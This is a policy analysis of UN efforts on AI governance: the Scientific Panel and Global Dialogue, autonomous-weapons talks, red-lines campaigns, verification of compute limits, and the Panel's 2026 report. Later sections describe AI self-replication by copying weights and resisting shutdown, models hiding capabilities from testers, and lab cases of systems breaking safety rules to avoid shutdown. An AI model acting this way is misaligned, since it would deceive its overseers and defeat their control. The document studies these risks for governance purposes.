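A panel under such a restriction can still have considerable influence. In 2018 the climate panel reported that keeping warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around the middle of the century. It did not tell governments to do this, but they had already named 1.5 degrees as a goal in the Paris Agreement, so the implication was clear. Governments have not agreed on a comparable goal for AI, such as a maximum acceptable chance of losing control. Until they do, the AI panel can describe a danger and the effects of possible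 remedies, but readers must judge for themselves whether the danger is too great.

Clause 2 requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and to keep doing so after appointment. The resolution lists no disqualifying interests, and employees of AI companies may serve.

Under **Clause 3**, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The criteria are expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. The Secretary-General must also give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments nominate. Diplomats removed this phrase in July and restored it in August. It gives governments some influence over who joins, though the limit of two members per country prevents any one government from dominating.

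Clause 4 sets up the Global Dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation" and share lessons. Governments, companies and other groups may take part. The Assembly listed seven subjects, including "the development of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", human rights, human oversight and compatibility between national rules. The Assembly treats AI development as something to encourage. One of the subjects is the development of open models, and the stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and close digital divides. A delegate could still propose a pause under the heading of safe development, since the clause doesn't forbid it.

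Under **clauses 5 to 7**, the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN conference. The president of the Assembly appoints two co-chairs, again one from each group of countries, who choose the main topics and write a summary. The summary is the co-chairs' own and does not require any state's agreement.

In clause 8, the Assembly asks the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to consult governments on common understandings about priorities. These understandings will feed into the review of the Compact and are the only product of the process on which governments are supposed to agree.

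Under clauses 9 to 12, the panel and the Dialogue are to contribute to capacity-building, and the Secretary-General must find staff for them "within existing resources and mandates". Anyone may donate as long as the donation is public. The Assembly may decide whether the terms of both bodies continue when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. Because the panel depends on donations and faces a review within two years, it has some reason to avoid offending the governments that pay for it.

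Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may inspect a data centre, demand documents from a company, license a model or order anyone to stop. The panel may not give advice based on its conclusions. The Dialogue may discuss limits on development but has no procedure for adopting them. On the scale of five positions, the panel can warn and the Dialogue can help governments compare tests and standards.

Any delegation could have demanded a vote, but none did. The UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, contains no American statement on the AI resolution, though the United States forced a vote that morning on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. Four weeks later, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised international control of AI.

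### The launch, September 2025

On 25 September 2025, the day after Kratsios's speech, the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, chaired a three-hour informal meeting to launch the Dialogue. The programme in the United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025) lists the prime ministers of Spain and Bhutan and China's vice minister Ma Zhaoxu among the opening speakers. Delegates received four questions, including one about what arrangements "could accelerate innovation" while closing divides and protecting human rights and another about the risks of AI's current course, but none about whether to slow AI development.

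In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) said AI was "too fast for our current rules", but the remedy she proposed was faster governance. Her other concerns were that a few companies and countries dominated the technology and that it consumed a great deal of energy.

Guterres told the meeting that the Scientific Panel would be "the world's early-warning system and evidence engine". This is a more urgent task than the one states had approved, since resolution 79/325 does not mention early warning, although the zero draft of the Compact had included it. The panel's warnings will often be late because it reports once a year on other people's research. Its thematic briefs could partly fill the gap, since the experts may publish them when they see a need. Guterres also announced talks on a fund for AI capacity, which would revive another idea from the early drafts,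 but he did not mention limits of any kind that afternoon.

### The vote on the 40 members

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). Guterres published a list of 40 people on 4 February 2026. The list included two nominations from the United States, according to IISD (2026).

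Eight days later the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 member states did not vote. The panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029, and they published a first report in July 2026.

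The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, not to "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She also invoked national sovereignty.

The legal part of this objection is weak. Article 13 of the Charter requires the Assembly to initiate studies that promote economic and social cooperation, and a panel that summarises research carries out that kind of study. The panel's experts also cannot regulate anything, because they may not prescribe policy. The objection makes more sense as a worry about later steps. The climate panel also began by summarising research, and its first report, in 1990, helped lead to a climate treaty two years later. A government that opposes any international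 rules on AI has a reason to resist a body whose findings could justify them.

Ukraine's objection was narrower. Its representative supported the panel but not the expert Russia had nominated, who he said had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Clause 2 requires members to disclose such ties but does not specify which are acceptable. The UN's summary gives no reasons for Paraguay or Tunisia.

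The United States was isolated even among its partners. Australia, Canada, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine joined the European Union's statement welcoming the panel. Britain asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. China wanted them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

Countries could support the panel without supporting restraint. Spain's representative, whose country had led the negotiations together with Costa Rica, quoted his prime minister as saying, "AI may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable." Someone who accepts that AI may be unstoppable has little reason to support a conditional halt or a pause.

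### Access before restraint

Developing countries had pressed for access throughout. When the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, called "robust and inclusive capacity-building provisions" its first priority (Group of 77, 2025). At the vote on the members, it asked for affordable finance, access to data and technology transfer, aiming for "technological autonomy" (Group of 77, 2026). It also wanted developing countries to manage AI's risks, but did not ask anyone to develop AI more slowly.

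Countries with too few doctors and teachers expect AI to help them most, so they have more to lose from delay. They also do little of the work that shapes the technology. Africa produces only about 2% of AI research, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of a meeting of diplomats and experts. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) argues at length that a country that can only use models trained elsewhere has no say over which languages they handle well or which safety tests they pass. Many governments also suspect that rules written now would preserve the current leaders' advantage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its exception for five nuclear powers, gives them grounds for this suspicion.

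This applies to some limits on development more than others. Licensing would hurt latecomers if it were expensive, and participants in the diplomats' meeting warned that complicated compliance rules could shut out small firms. A compute cap set at the level of the largest training runs would restrict almost only American and Chinese companies and give everyone else time to catch up. But it would also hurt poorer countries, which often adopt cheaper versions of frontier models a year or so after the originals, because fewer good cheap versions would be available if fewer new frontier models were built.

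Eight days after the vote, Guterres said at an event on science and AI governance that science-based governance "is not a brake on progress", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* (2026). He said that if countries agree on how to test systems and measure risk, a start-up in New Delhi can sell anywhere without passing a different test in each market, and "safety can travel with the technology". A health ministry that cannot afford its own testing laboratory could also rely on results from someone else's. Diplomats at the United Nations Foundation's meeting reported that governments "do not want to choose between innovation and safety".

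At the same event, Soumya Swaminathan, formerly chief scientist of the World Health Organization, added that safety rules could fail in poorer countries if those countries had no part in writing them. Some of the organisation's recommendations during the pandemic had suited rich countries but failed in poor ones. Similarly, testing a medical chatbot only in English gives little indication of how well it would work in a clinic that uses Hausa.

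The reply is a convincing argument for common tests and standards, and it gives developing countries a reason to want both access and safety. It does not support limits on development, and Guterres did not intend it to. He argued that shared guardrails would let innovation "move faster in the right direction".

Developing countries have a different reason to consider such limits. If a company in California or Hangzhou lost control of a system, their people could suffer as much as anyone despite having no part in building it, and they would have fewer resources to respond. Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the panel, spoke at the same event as Guterres and repeated his argument that governments should take a possible catastrophe seriously even without proof. The Group of 77 has enough members to pass an Assembly resolution asking the leading companies to hold back. It could demand access to existing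 AI in return, much as states without nuclear weapons obtained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. In the Assembly's decisions up to February 2026, governments promised to work toward access but did not ask for restraint on development in exchange.

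## Bans and red lines proposed within and around the UN, 2018 to 2026

While member states negotiated over access to civilian AI, Guterres called for a ban on some weapons, and Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, asked governments to suspend the sale of certain AI systems. By 2025, groups close to the UN were also proposing rules that would affect how companies train frontier models, though these groups had no power to impose them.

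### Autonomous weapons and the 2026 deadline

Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons politically unacceptable and morally repugnant since 2018, according to Greater Kashmir's *Need for new international guidelines*. In *A New Agenda for Peace*, in July 2023, he asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. That October, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), urged world leaders to open negotiations and conclude them by 2026, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. Guterres repeated the 2026 deadline in a 2024 report to the General Assembly and again in May 2025.

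Guterres has formally asked states to outlaw weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes two kinds that a treaty should prohibit: weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force, and weapons that deliberately target people. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles could therefore stay legal, with limits on where and for how long it runs, but a drone that searches a town for people to kill could not. Guterres's slogan to the Assembly on 22 September 2026, "Killer robots must have no place in our future", reported in Moyo's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* (2026), is broader than his proposal.

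A treaty could ban states from developing such weapons as well as using them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical weapons. It would still not limit frontier AI, even if an army built such a weapon around a company's general-purpose model.

The General Assembly has voted for action on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its first resolution passed by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, its second by 166 to 3 with 15, and its third, in December 2025, by 164 to 6 with 7. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. In 2026, 163 states supported another, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a notice from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. These resolutions led to a report and to consultations in New York, but not to treaty negotiations.

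The main talks on autonomous weapons have taken place in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Until 2026, their expert group had a mandate only to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025).

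In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Agreeing on a definition took more than a decade, and by then states could no longer meet the deadline. The talks' chairman, Robert in den Bosch, had said in March that they would realistically miss it, ThePrint reported. In a second appeal, published in August and carried by the ICRC, Guterres and Spoljaric asked for negotiations to "begin now" and gave no date for finishing them.

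### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The parties to the weapons convention met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should follow. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres asked them in a video message to move toward a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument.

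*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording over the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and reconstructs some of the closed sessions from what delegates said in the corridors. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the draft became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which already left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

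The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. That law does apply to every weapon, and it includes a duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But an officer can comply with that duty only by foreseeing roughly what the weapon will hit, and the proposed ban is aimed at weapons whose targets nobody can foresee even roughly.

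Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but said people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The result is a step forward, since drafting an instrument goes further than drafting elements of one. But any single state can still block the process as easily as before, and Guterres will leave office without a treaty.

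Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they wrote the 1997 treaty banning landmines without the largest military powers. They would get clear rules quickly and might stigmatize the weapons, but a new treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

The episode is discouraging for anyone who wants a binding limit on frontier AI. Guterres had campaigned against these weapons for eight years, most governments agreed with him, and the ban would not have affected the civilian AI industry. It might help that rivals have more reason to agree on preventing a loss of control over AI. An army expects to gain from its own autonomous weapons, whereas a country that loses control of an AI system would be among its victims.

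### Human control of nuclear weapons

That kind of shared interest helps explain why Presidents Biden and Xi reached an agreement on nuclear weapons in November 2024. Neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and neither had to give up a weapon or a company's product. Their agreement was a political statement, with no inspections or penalties.

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it. The resolution asks nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control, a principle Guterres had asked the Security Council for in 2023.

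All of these texts limit a use of AI that outsiders would struggle to check, because no nuclear power is likely to show inspectors its command software. A rule about who makes the final decision may also fail to address much of the danger. Suppose an AI warning system reports with 98% confidence that 200 missiles are on their way, and a president has four minutes to respond. The president would give the order, as the principle requires, but would have almost nothing to base it on except the system's assessment.

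### The Bachelet moratorium and UNESCO's prohibitions

In September 2021, Michelle Bachelet, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards were in place. This was eighteen months before the open letter calling for a six-month pause by AI labs. Her office's report, *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), also recommended that governments ban AI applications that cannot be used without violating human rights law. It proposed a separate moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public places, such as cameras that identify people by their faces, at least until the authorities could show that the technology met privacy standards and was neither seriously inaccurate nor discriminatory.

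Bachelet's moratorium is a conditional halt on selling and using AI, which would end once a stated condition was met. A company could still develop a face-recognition system during the moratorium, though it might have little incentive to without customers. Bachelet was concerned about harm to people whom governments and companies watch, score or profile, and she did not propose slowing research on more capable models.

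A High Commissioner can investigate, publish and persuade, but cannot give orders to governments. Still, her wording seems to have remained in use after her term. The call to stop using certain AI systems in the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution closely resembles the ban in her report, but the resolution omits the moratorium, and with it the restriction on sales.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their conduct in many parts of life and rewarding or punishing them accordingly. The Recommendation also states that, as a rule, people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI.

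This text is a weaker precedent than campaigners suggest when they cite it, as they often do, as a prohibition that all 193 UNESCO members accepted. Through a recommendation, UNESCO invites governments to pass laws and report on their progress but does not oblige them to. The United States was not a member in 2021. The text also does not define how much surveillance counts as "mass", so a government with cameras on every street can support the prohibition and deny that it applies to them. Like Bachelet's proposal, the text limits how AI is used.

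### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, a group of scientists, former politicians and campaigners asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, presented the appeal in an address at the General Assembly, but neither the appeal nor her speech made red lines a UN position.

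The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state or ministers. Among them are Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the General Assembly, and Yi Zeng, who briefed the Security Council in 2023. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, also signed, so people inside the leading companies were willing to ask for binding limits, at least in general terms.

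The signatories want red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but they endorse no particular line and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This made it easier for people with different fears to sign, but a signature therefore shows little about which limit the signatory supports. The organisers give examples, sorted into uses of AI and behaviours of AI systems. Sorting eight of these by the stage that each would restrict groups them differently.

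| Example | What the rule would forbid | Stage restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons | Use |
| Autonomous weapons | Deploying or using weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use |
| Surveillance | Using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | Use |
| Mass persuasion | Deploying AI that persuades better than human experts in order to manipulate large populations | Use |
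| Cyberattacks | Releasing, without control, agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Release |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that helps people develop such weapons | Release |
| Self-replication | Developing or deploying AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation | Development and release |
| Termination | Developing AI that people could not shut down at once after losing control of it | Development |

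Only the last two would restrict building a model that its developer never released. The organisers' ideas about enforcement go further than most of their examples. They expect national regulators to license advanced AI systems, and suggest an international body, modelled on organisations such as the IAEA, to check that companies and countries comply. They also note that OpenAI promises in its own safety framework to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of cyberattack capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. A treaty could turn such promises into law, and companies now disadvantaged by holding back alone might welcome that.

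The campaign's claim that red lines are the "lowest common denominator" is harder to accept. It is true of nuclear launch authority but was not true of autonomous weapons, which are on the same list. The United States also rejected centralised international control of AI two days after the launch.

The organisers proposed several routes for 2026. The Scientific Panel could publish a brief on red lines that outsiders can verify, the Global Dialogue could produce a list, and the Assembly could then invite negotiations, or a group of willing countries could start them. By mid-2026 the organisers had held six workshops in five countries and spoken with diplomats from more than twenty. They reported that participants everywhere raised the same six dangers, including loss of control, though workshops attract people who already take the subject seriously. By early December 2026, governments had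 not reached the agreement the campaign wanted.

### From a ban on self-replication to a rule about training

The campaign's example on self-replication would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". If governments put that wording into a treaty, a rule about what an AI system may do could turn into a rule about how a company may train one.

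To replicate on its own, a model would have to copy its weights out of its developer's data centre, obtain another computer, start running there, and stay running when people tried to stop it. If the steps are independent and the model succeeds at each one half the time, the whole attempt succeeds about 6% of the time. With 80% success at each step, the attempt succeeds 41% of the time, and with 95%, 81%. Moderate improvements in ordinary skills therefore greatly increase the forbidden capability.

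The skills needed for self-replication are ordinary because customers pay for most of them. Software agents move files, rent servers, install software and recover from faults as part of their job. A company that trains a better programming agent will probably also train a better self-replicator, whether or not it intends to.

The campaign's wording forbids the capability to replicate, so the company would break the rule as soon as it had a model that could replicate, even if the model had never tried and its security was perfect. If a treaty forbade only the act of replication, the company could easily comply by securing the weights, monitoring the network for copying, and training the model to refuse. It could then train models as large as it liked.

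A company could avoid creating a model with the forbidden capability only by testing during training. Regulators might set the forbidden level at success in 20% of attempts and order the company to suspend a run at 5%, to leave a margin for error. The ban would then work as a conditional halt. If the capability tended to appear suddenly between two tests, even a wide margin would not be enough. Regulators might then prefer to cap training compute below the level at which they expected the capability to appear, although this would also stop many harmless models.

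A model might also deceive its testers by hiding its ability to replicate, in which case it would pass and training would continue. According to Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, Bengio, by then co-chair of the Scientific Panel, said in Geneva in July 2026 that frontier models can deceive humans and recognise when they are being tested.

The phrase about human authorisation might let a company argue that the ban did not apply because it had authorised its AI to help design the next model, although rapid self-improvement is one of the things the drafters fear. Removing the exception would outlaw research that companies already do. If negotiators kept it, they would need to decide whose permission counts, because the rule would restrict almost nothing if a manager could give permission and would become a licensing requirement if only a regulator could.

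The organisers cite expert forecasts that AI could be able to replicate and spread on the internet in late 2025 at the earliest, with 2027 as the median. If those forecasts are roughly right, the ban would affect the next models companies want to build, so governments would find it harder to accept than a ban on something that seemed decades away.

### The report on artificial general intelligence

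A panel of experts had already proposed a treaty that could contain such rules. In May 2025 it gave *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* to the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an informal group of former Assembly presidents. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a research organisation that studies the future, chaired the panel. Its members included Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Jaan Tallinn, who had served on the Advisory Body.

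The panel made four main proposals for the Assembly to consider:

- a global observatory to track progress toward AGI and warn governments;
- an international system of best practices and certification for safe AGI;
- a UN framework convention on AGI;
- a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI, possibly something like the IAEA.

The convention would come closest to limiting development. It would sort AGI systems into tiers of risk, with stronger international measures for the higher tiers. The measures range from common standards and licensing to joint research facilities for riskier work, and include "red lines or tripwires on AGI development". A tripwire would halt development if a specified condition were met. The Advisory Body had only suggested, in a footnote, that a dialogue might discuss such limits. This panel recommended a treaty containing them, but left negotiators to define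 the tripwires.

In a framework convention, states first agree on aims and procedures and add firm commitments later, so a hesitant government can join before it accepts any limit. The method is slow. Governments agreed on the climate change framework convention in 1992 and took another 23 years to reach the Paris Agreement. The panel thought AGI might arrive within the decade, so a convention on AGI would help in time only if its first version contained some of the tripwires, which would make it much harder to negotiate.

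The former presidents have no votes and cannot bind the Assembly. Three months after the report, the Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which overlap with the proposed observatory but are not connected to licences or tripwires. The report and the red-lines appeal are not two separate signs of opinion at the UN, since Bengio, Russell and Xue were involved in both.

### How outsiders could verify a limit

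A halt would be of little use if no one could tell whether a rival had obeyed it. The Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board examined that problem in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (13 June 2025). The Board consists of independent scientists and the chief scientists of UN bodies. It advises UN leaders but cannot bind anyone, and a disclaimer on the brief's first page says that its views are not necessarily the UN's.

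Board members began with the point that direct inspection is weak, because researchers do not understand the inner workings of frontier models well enough to prove to another party what a model can do or will try to do. Outsiders have a better chance of checking how much computing power a developer has, where it is, and whether the developer uses it to train models or to run them. Like Belfield, the Board pointed out that large training sites are hard to hide and that few companies supply the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

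**Compute-based reporting** is the method that the Board considered feasible now. Before training a highly capable model, a developer would notify its government or an international body. The company supplying the computing power, such as a cloud provider, would check for this notice and refuse access if there was none. Small projects would be exempt. Governments would learn who was training large models and where, and could add a licensing requirement by limiting access to certified developers.

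With that last step, verification becomes a limit on development. The Board wrote that reporting "could enable a licensing system", without recommending that governments adopt one or suggesting when they should refuse a licence. It also noted that developers might avoid checks by renting chips in another country. Another gap is that no separate supplier can refuse a developer that owns its data centres, as the largest often do, or a government running a secret project on its own chips. Reporting would therefore catch careless or minor developers more reliably than a determined major power.

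For rivals that distrust each other, the Board described several technical methods.

| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Recent chips can run a test on a secret model and reveal only the result | It probably cannot withstand every attack by a state |
| Added meters | Devices that detect tampering measure a chip's energy use and its traffic with other chips | They cannot show what the chips are computing |
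| New chips with built-in checks | The hardware proves what it has computed, and might enforce limits on it | They would take years to develop and install widely, and some experts doubt they can work |
| Neutral data centres | Rival countries jointly build and guard a site for sensitive work | Each side must agree to put that work there |

The meters rely on patterns in how chips exchange data. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data for weeks, while chips that answer users' questions usually work in smaller groups. An inspector who saw thousands of chips in constant contact would have reason to suspect an undeclared training run, but would learn nothing about the model itself, such as whether it was designed for medicine or cyberattacks. Meters therefore suit a compute cap better than a ban on a particular capability, such as self-replication.

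All the hardware methods need protection from sabotage. A country might smuggle in unregistered chips or alter some before installing them, and it might fear that a rival had hidden a backdoor in the checking device. The Board proposed joint auditing of hardware and software, plus better security in supply chains and data centres. Inspection is also a risk for an honest party, because even the location or size of a data centre can reveal military secrets.

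Human auditors and protected whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps. An employee may know about a secret training run that no meter has recorded. But a whistleblower needs a safe way to speak, which some governments will not provide.

Experts disagree widely about whether hardware that would satisfy rival states can be built, how long it would take and what it would cost. The most optimistic estimate the Board reported was two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale. The most pessimistic was that it cannot be done. Guterres spoke of verifiable pauses in September 2026, fifteen months after the brief was published. Even on the optimistic schedule, work begun on the day of publication would not have been finished by then, so a pause in 2026 would have had to rely mostly on declarations, auditors and cloud companies' records.

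## The Scientific Panel's first report and the Geneva dialogue, March to September 2026

The Scientific Panel, whose members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026, first met in March. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue. The Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, had both supported the call for international red lines on AI in September 2025. The report proposes no red lines, partly because of the Panel's mandate and partly because of what its members chose to examine.

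### How the Panel wrote it

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) produced its *Preliminary Report* in about three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. At the launch, according to the United Nations transcript, Ressa said the writing had taken about a month and a half and the figures went only up to May. She said the 40 members came from 37 countries. They include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund helped pay for the work. UN staff supported the members but did not review or approve their findings.

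The members describe the text as a broad consensus and do not expect every member to endorse every point. Ressa said this affected the tone, because when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, "you don't drift toward the most alarming claim". She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

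That is a good reason to take its warnings seriously, since no faction could have inserted one alone. But it supports the safety warnings less strongly than it appears to, because several of those passages cite the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, so the two reports are not independent.

### The pace of AI progress

Panel members wrote that progress in AI capabilities has not slowed and is "potentially accelerating". Their evidence includes three difficult tests:

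- On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.
- On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, the best models answer about 95% of questions correctly, up from 36% in 2023.
- On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also used a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on various software tasks, then finds how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. (An agent is a system that plans and acts toward a goal using tools such as a web browser.) The task length agents can handle used to double every 6.6 months, but since October 2024 it has doubled every 4.6 months. An agent that can handle four-hour tasks today would handle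 14-hour tasks in a year at the older rate and 24-hour tasks at the newer one.

Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses, some of which the Panel lists. A model may have memorised the answers to a published test, which exaggerates progress. Tests can also understate progress, because many have become too easy to separate a very capable model from a better one, and because a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it. The Panel did not estimate the net effect. METR's measure also covers mainly software, where AI has advanced especially fast.

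In public, the co-chairs differed slightly on how certain the trend was. Ressa told reporters that the pace "is accelerating". Bengio said there was no evidence for some researchers' belief that AI had reached a plateau, but that companies could still "hit a wall" the next month. He wanted governments to prepare for both possibilities.

He worried more that AI might speed up its own development. On one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents outperform human researchers when given tasks of up to two hours, but succeed less often at eight-hour tasks. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. The Panel added that some forecasters expect this to accelerate progress, and that faster progress would make a loss of control more likely. Bengio said some people in the industry thought AI could be improving itself within 18 months to two years, but described himself as agnostic.

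### Safeguards that depend on goodwill

Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that the companies choose to share. The Scientific Panel concluded that without the kind of independent testing that medicines and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

The members described several ways to improve on this, each with a limitation. Researchers can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this helps only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. They can also train a second program to detect dishonesty from a model's internal activity, but outsiders seldom have the access this requires. Developers can monitor a model after release unless they have published its weights, which lets anyone run it unobserved. Governments and companies already use more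 than 40 types of governance instrument for AI, from legislation to codes of ethics, but rarely measure whether they work.

The Panel called the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma": policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late. It described the dilemma as "serious but not insurmountable" and recommended neither early action nor delay. It did not discuss a conditional halt, which is one possible answer because governments would agree in advance on what evidence should stop development and would not have to negotiate during an emergency.

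### Catastrophic harm and the confidence behind it

The members wrote in their summary that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", whether because people misuse AI or because systems escape human control.

The evidence for misuse is strongest in cybersecurity. In early 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model and similar systems found many unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. On a test of AI agents' ability to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Defenders can use the same ability to repair flaws, so it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The Panel was less sure about biological weapons. It wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous organisms, but that the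 extent of the risk remains "poorly understood".

The Scientific Panel said that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking" and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions. In laboratories, researchers have seen AI systems break safety rules to avoid shutdown, and there is growing evidence of agents violating instructions elsewhere.

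Both statements are well supported, but neither shows how likely a catastrophe is. An engineer may be unable to guarantee that a bridge will stand and still think it very unlikely to fall. The members gave no probability or date, and in July they did not present the views of experts who consider a catastrophic loss of control unlikely. They covered economics more fully, citing both a 15% relative fall in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect.

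The co-chairs went further than the report in the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa called the risks to societies, security and "our species" too high, a judgement about acceptable risk that the report itself avoids.

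### What the report contains on limits

The Scientific Panel did not discuss pauses, licensing or compute caps. It came closest in its chapter on agents, where the members wrote that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting must keep up so that society does "not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, "not build" would mean leaving some systems untrained, even if their developers promised never to release them. The rules that the members named are much milder than that.

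Leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed risk thresholds the companies set themselves, with no standard test and no outside check. Anthropic, for example, had already trained Mythos when it voluntarily limited the model's release to selected organisations. Ressa told reporters, "Restraint on the most powerful systems depends on developer goodwill."

The report's discussion of open models also contains an argument for acting before release. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and the Panel noted that researchers consistently want safety assessments before publication. Requiring models to pass such an assessment would amount to licensing their publication. The Panel did not call for such a requirement, and elsewhere it praised open models for helping poorer countries adapt AI to local needs.

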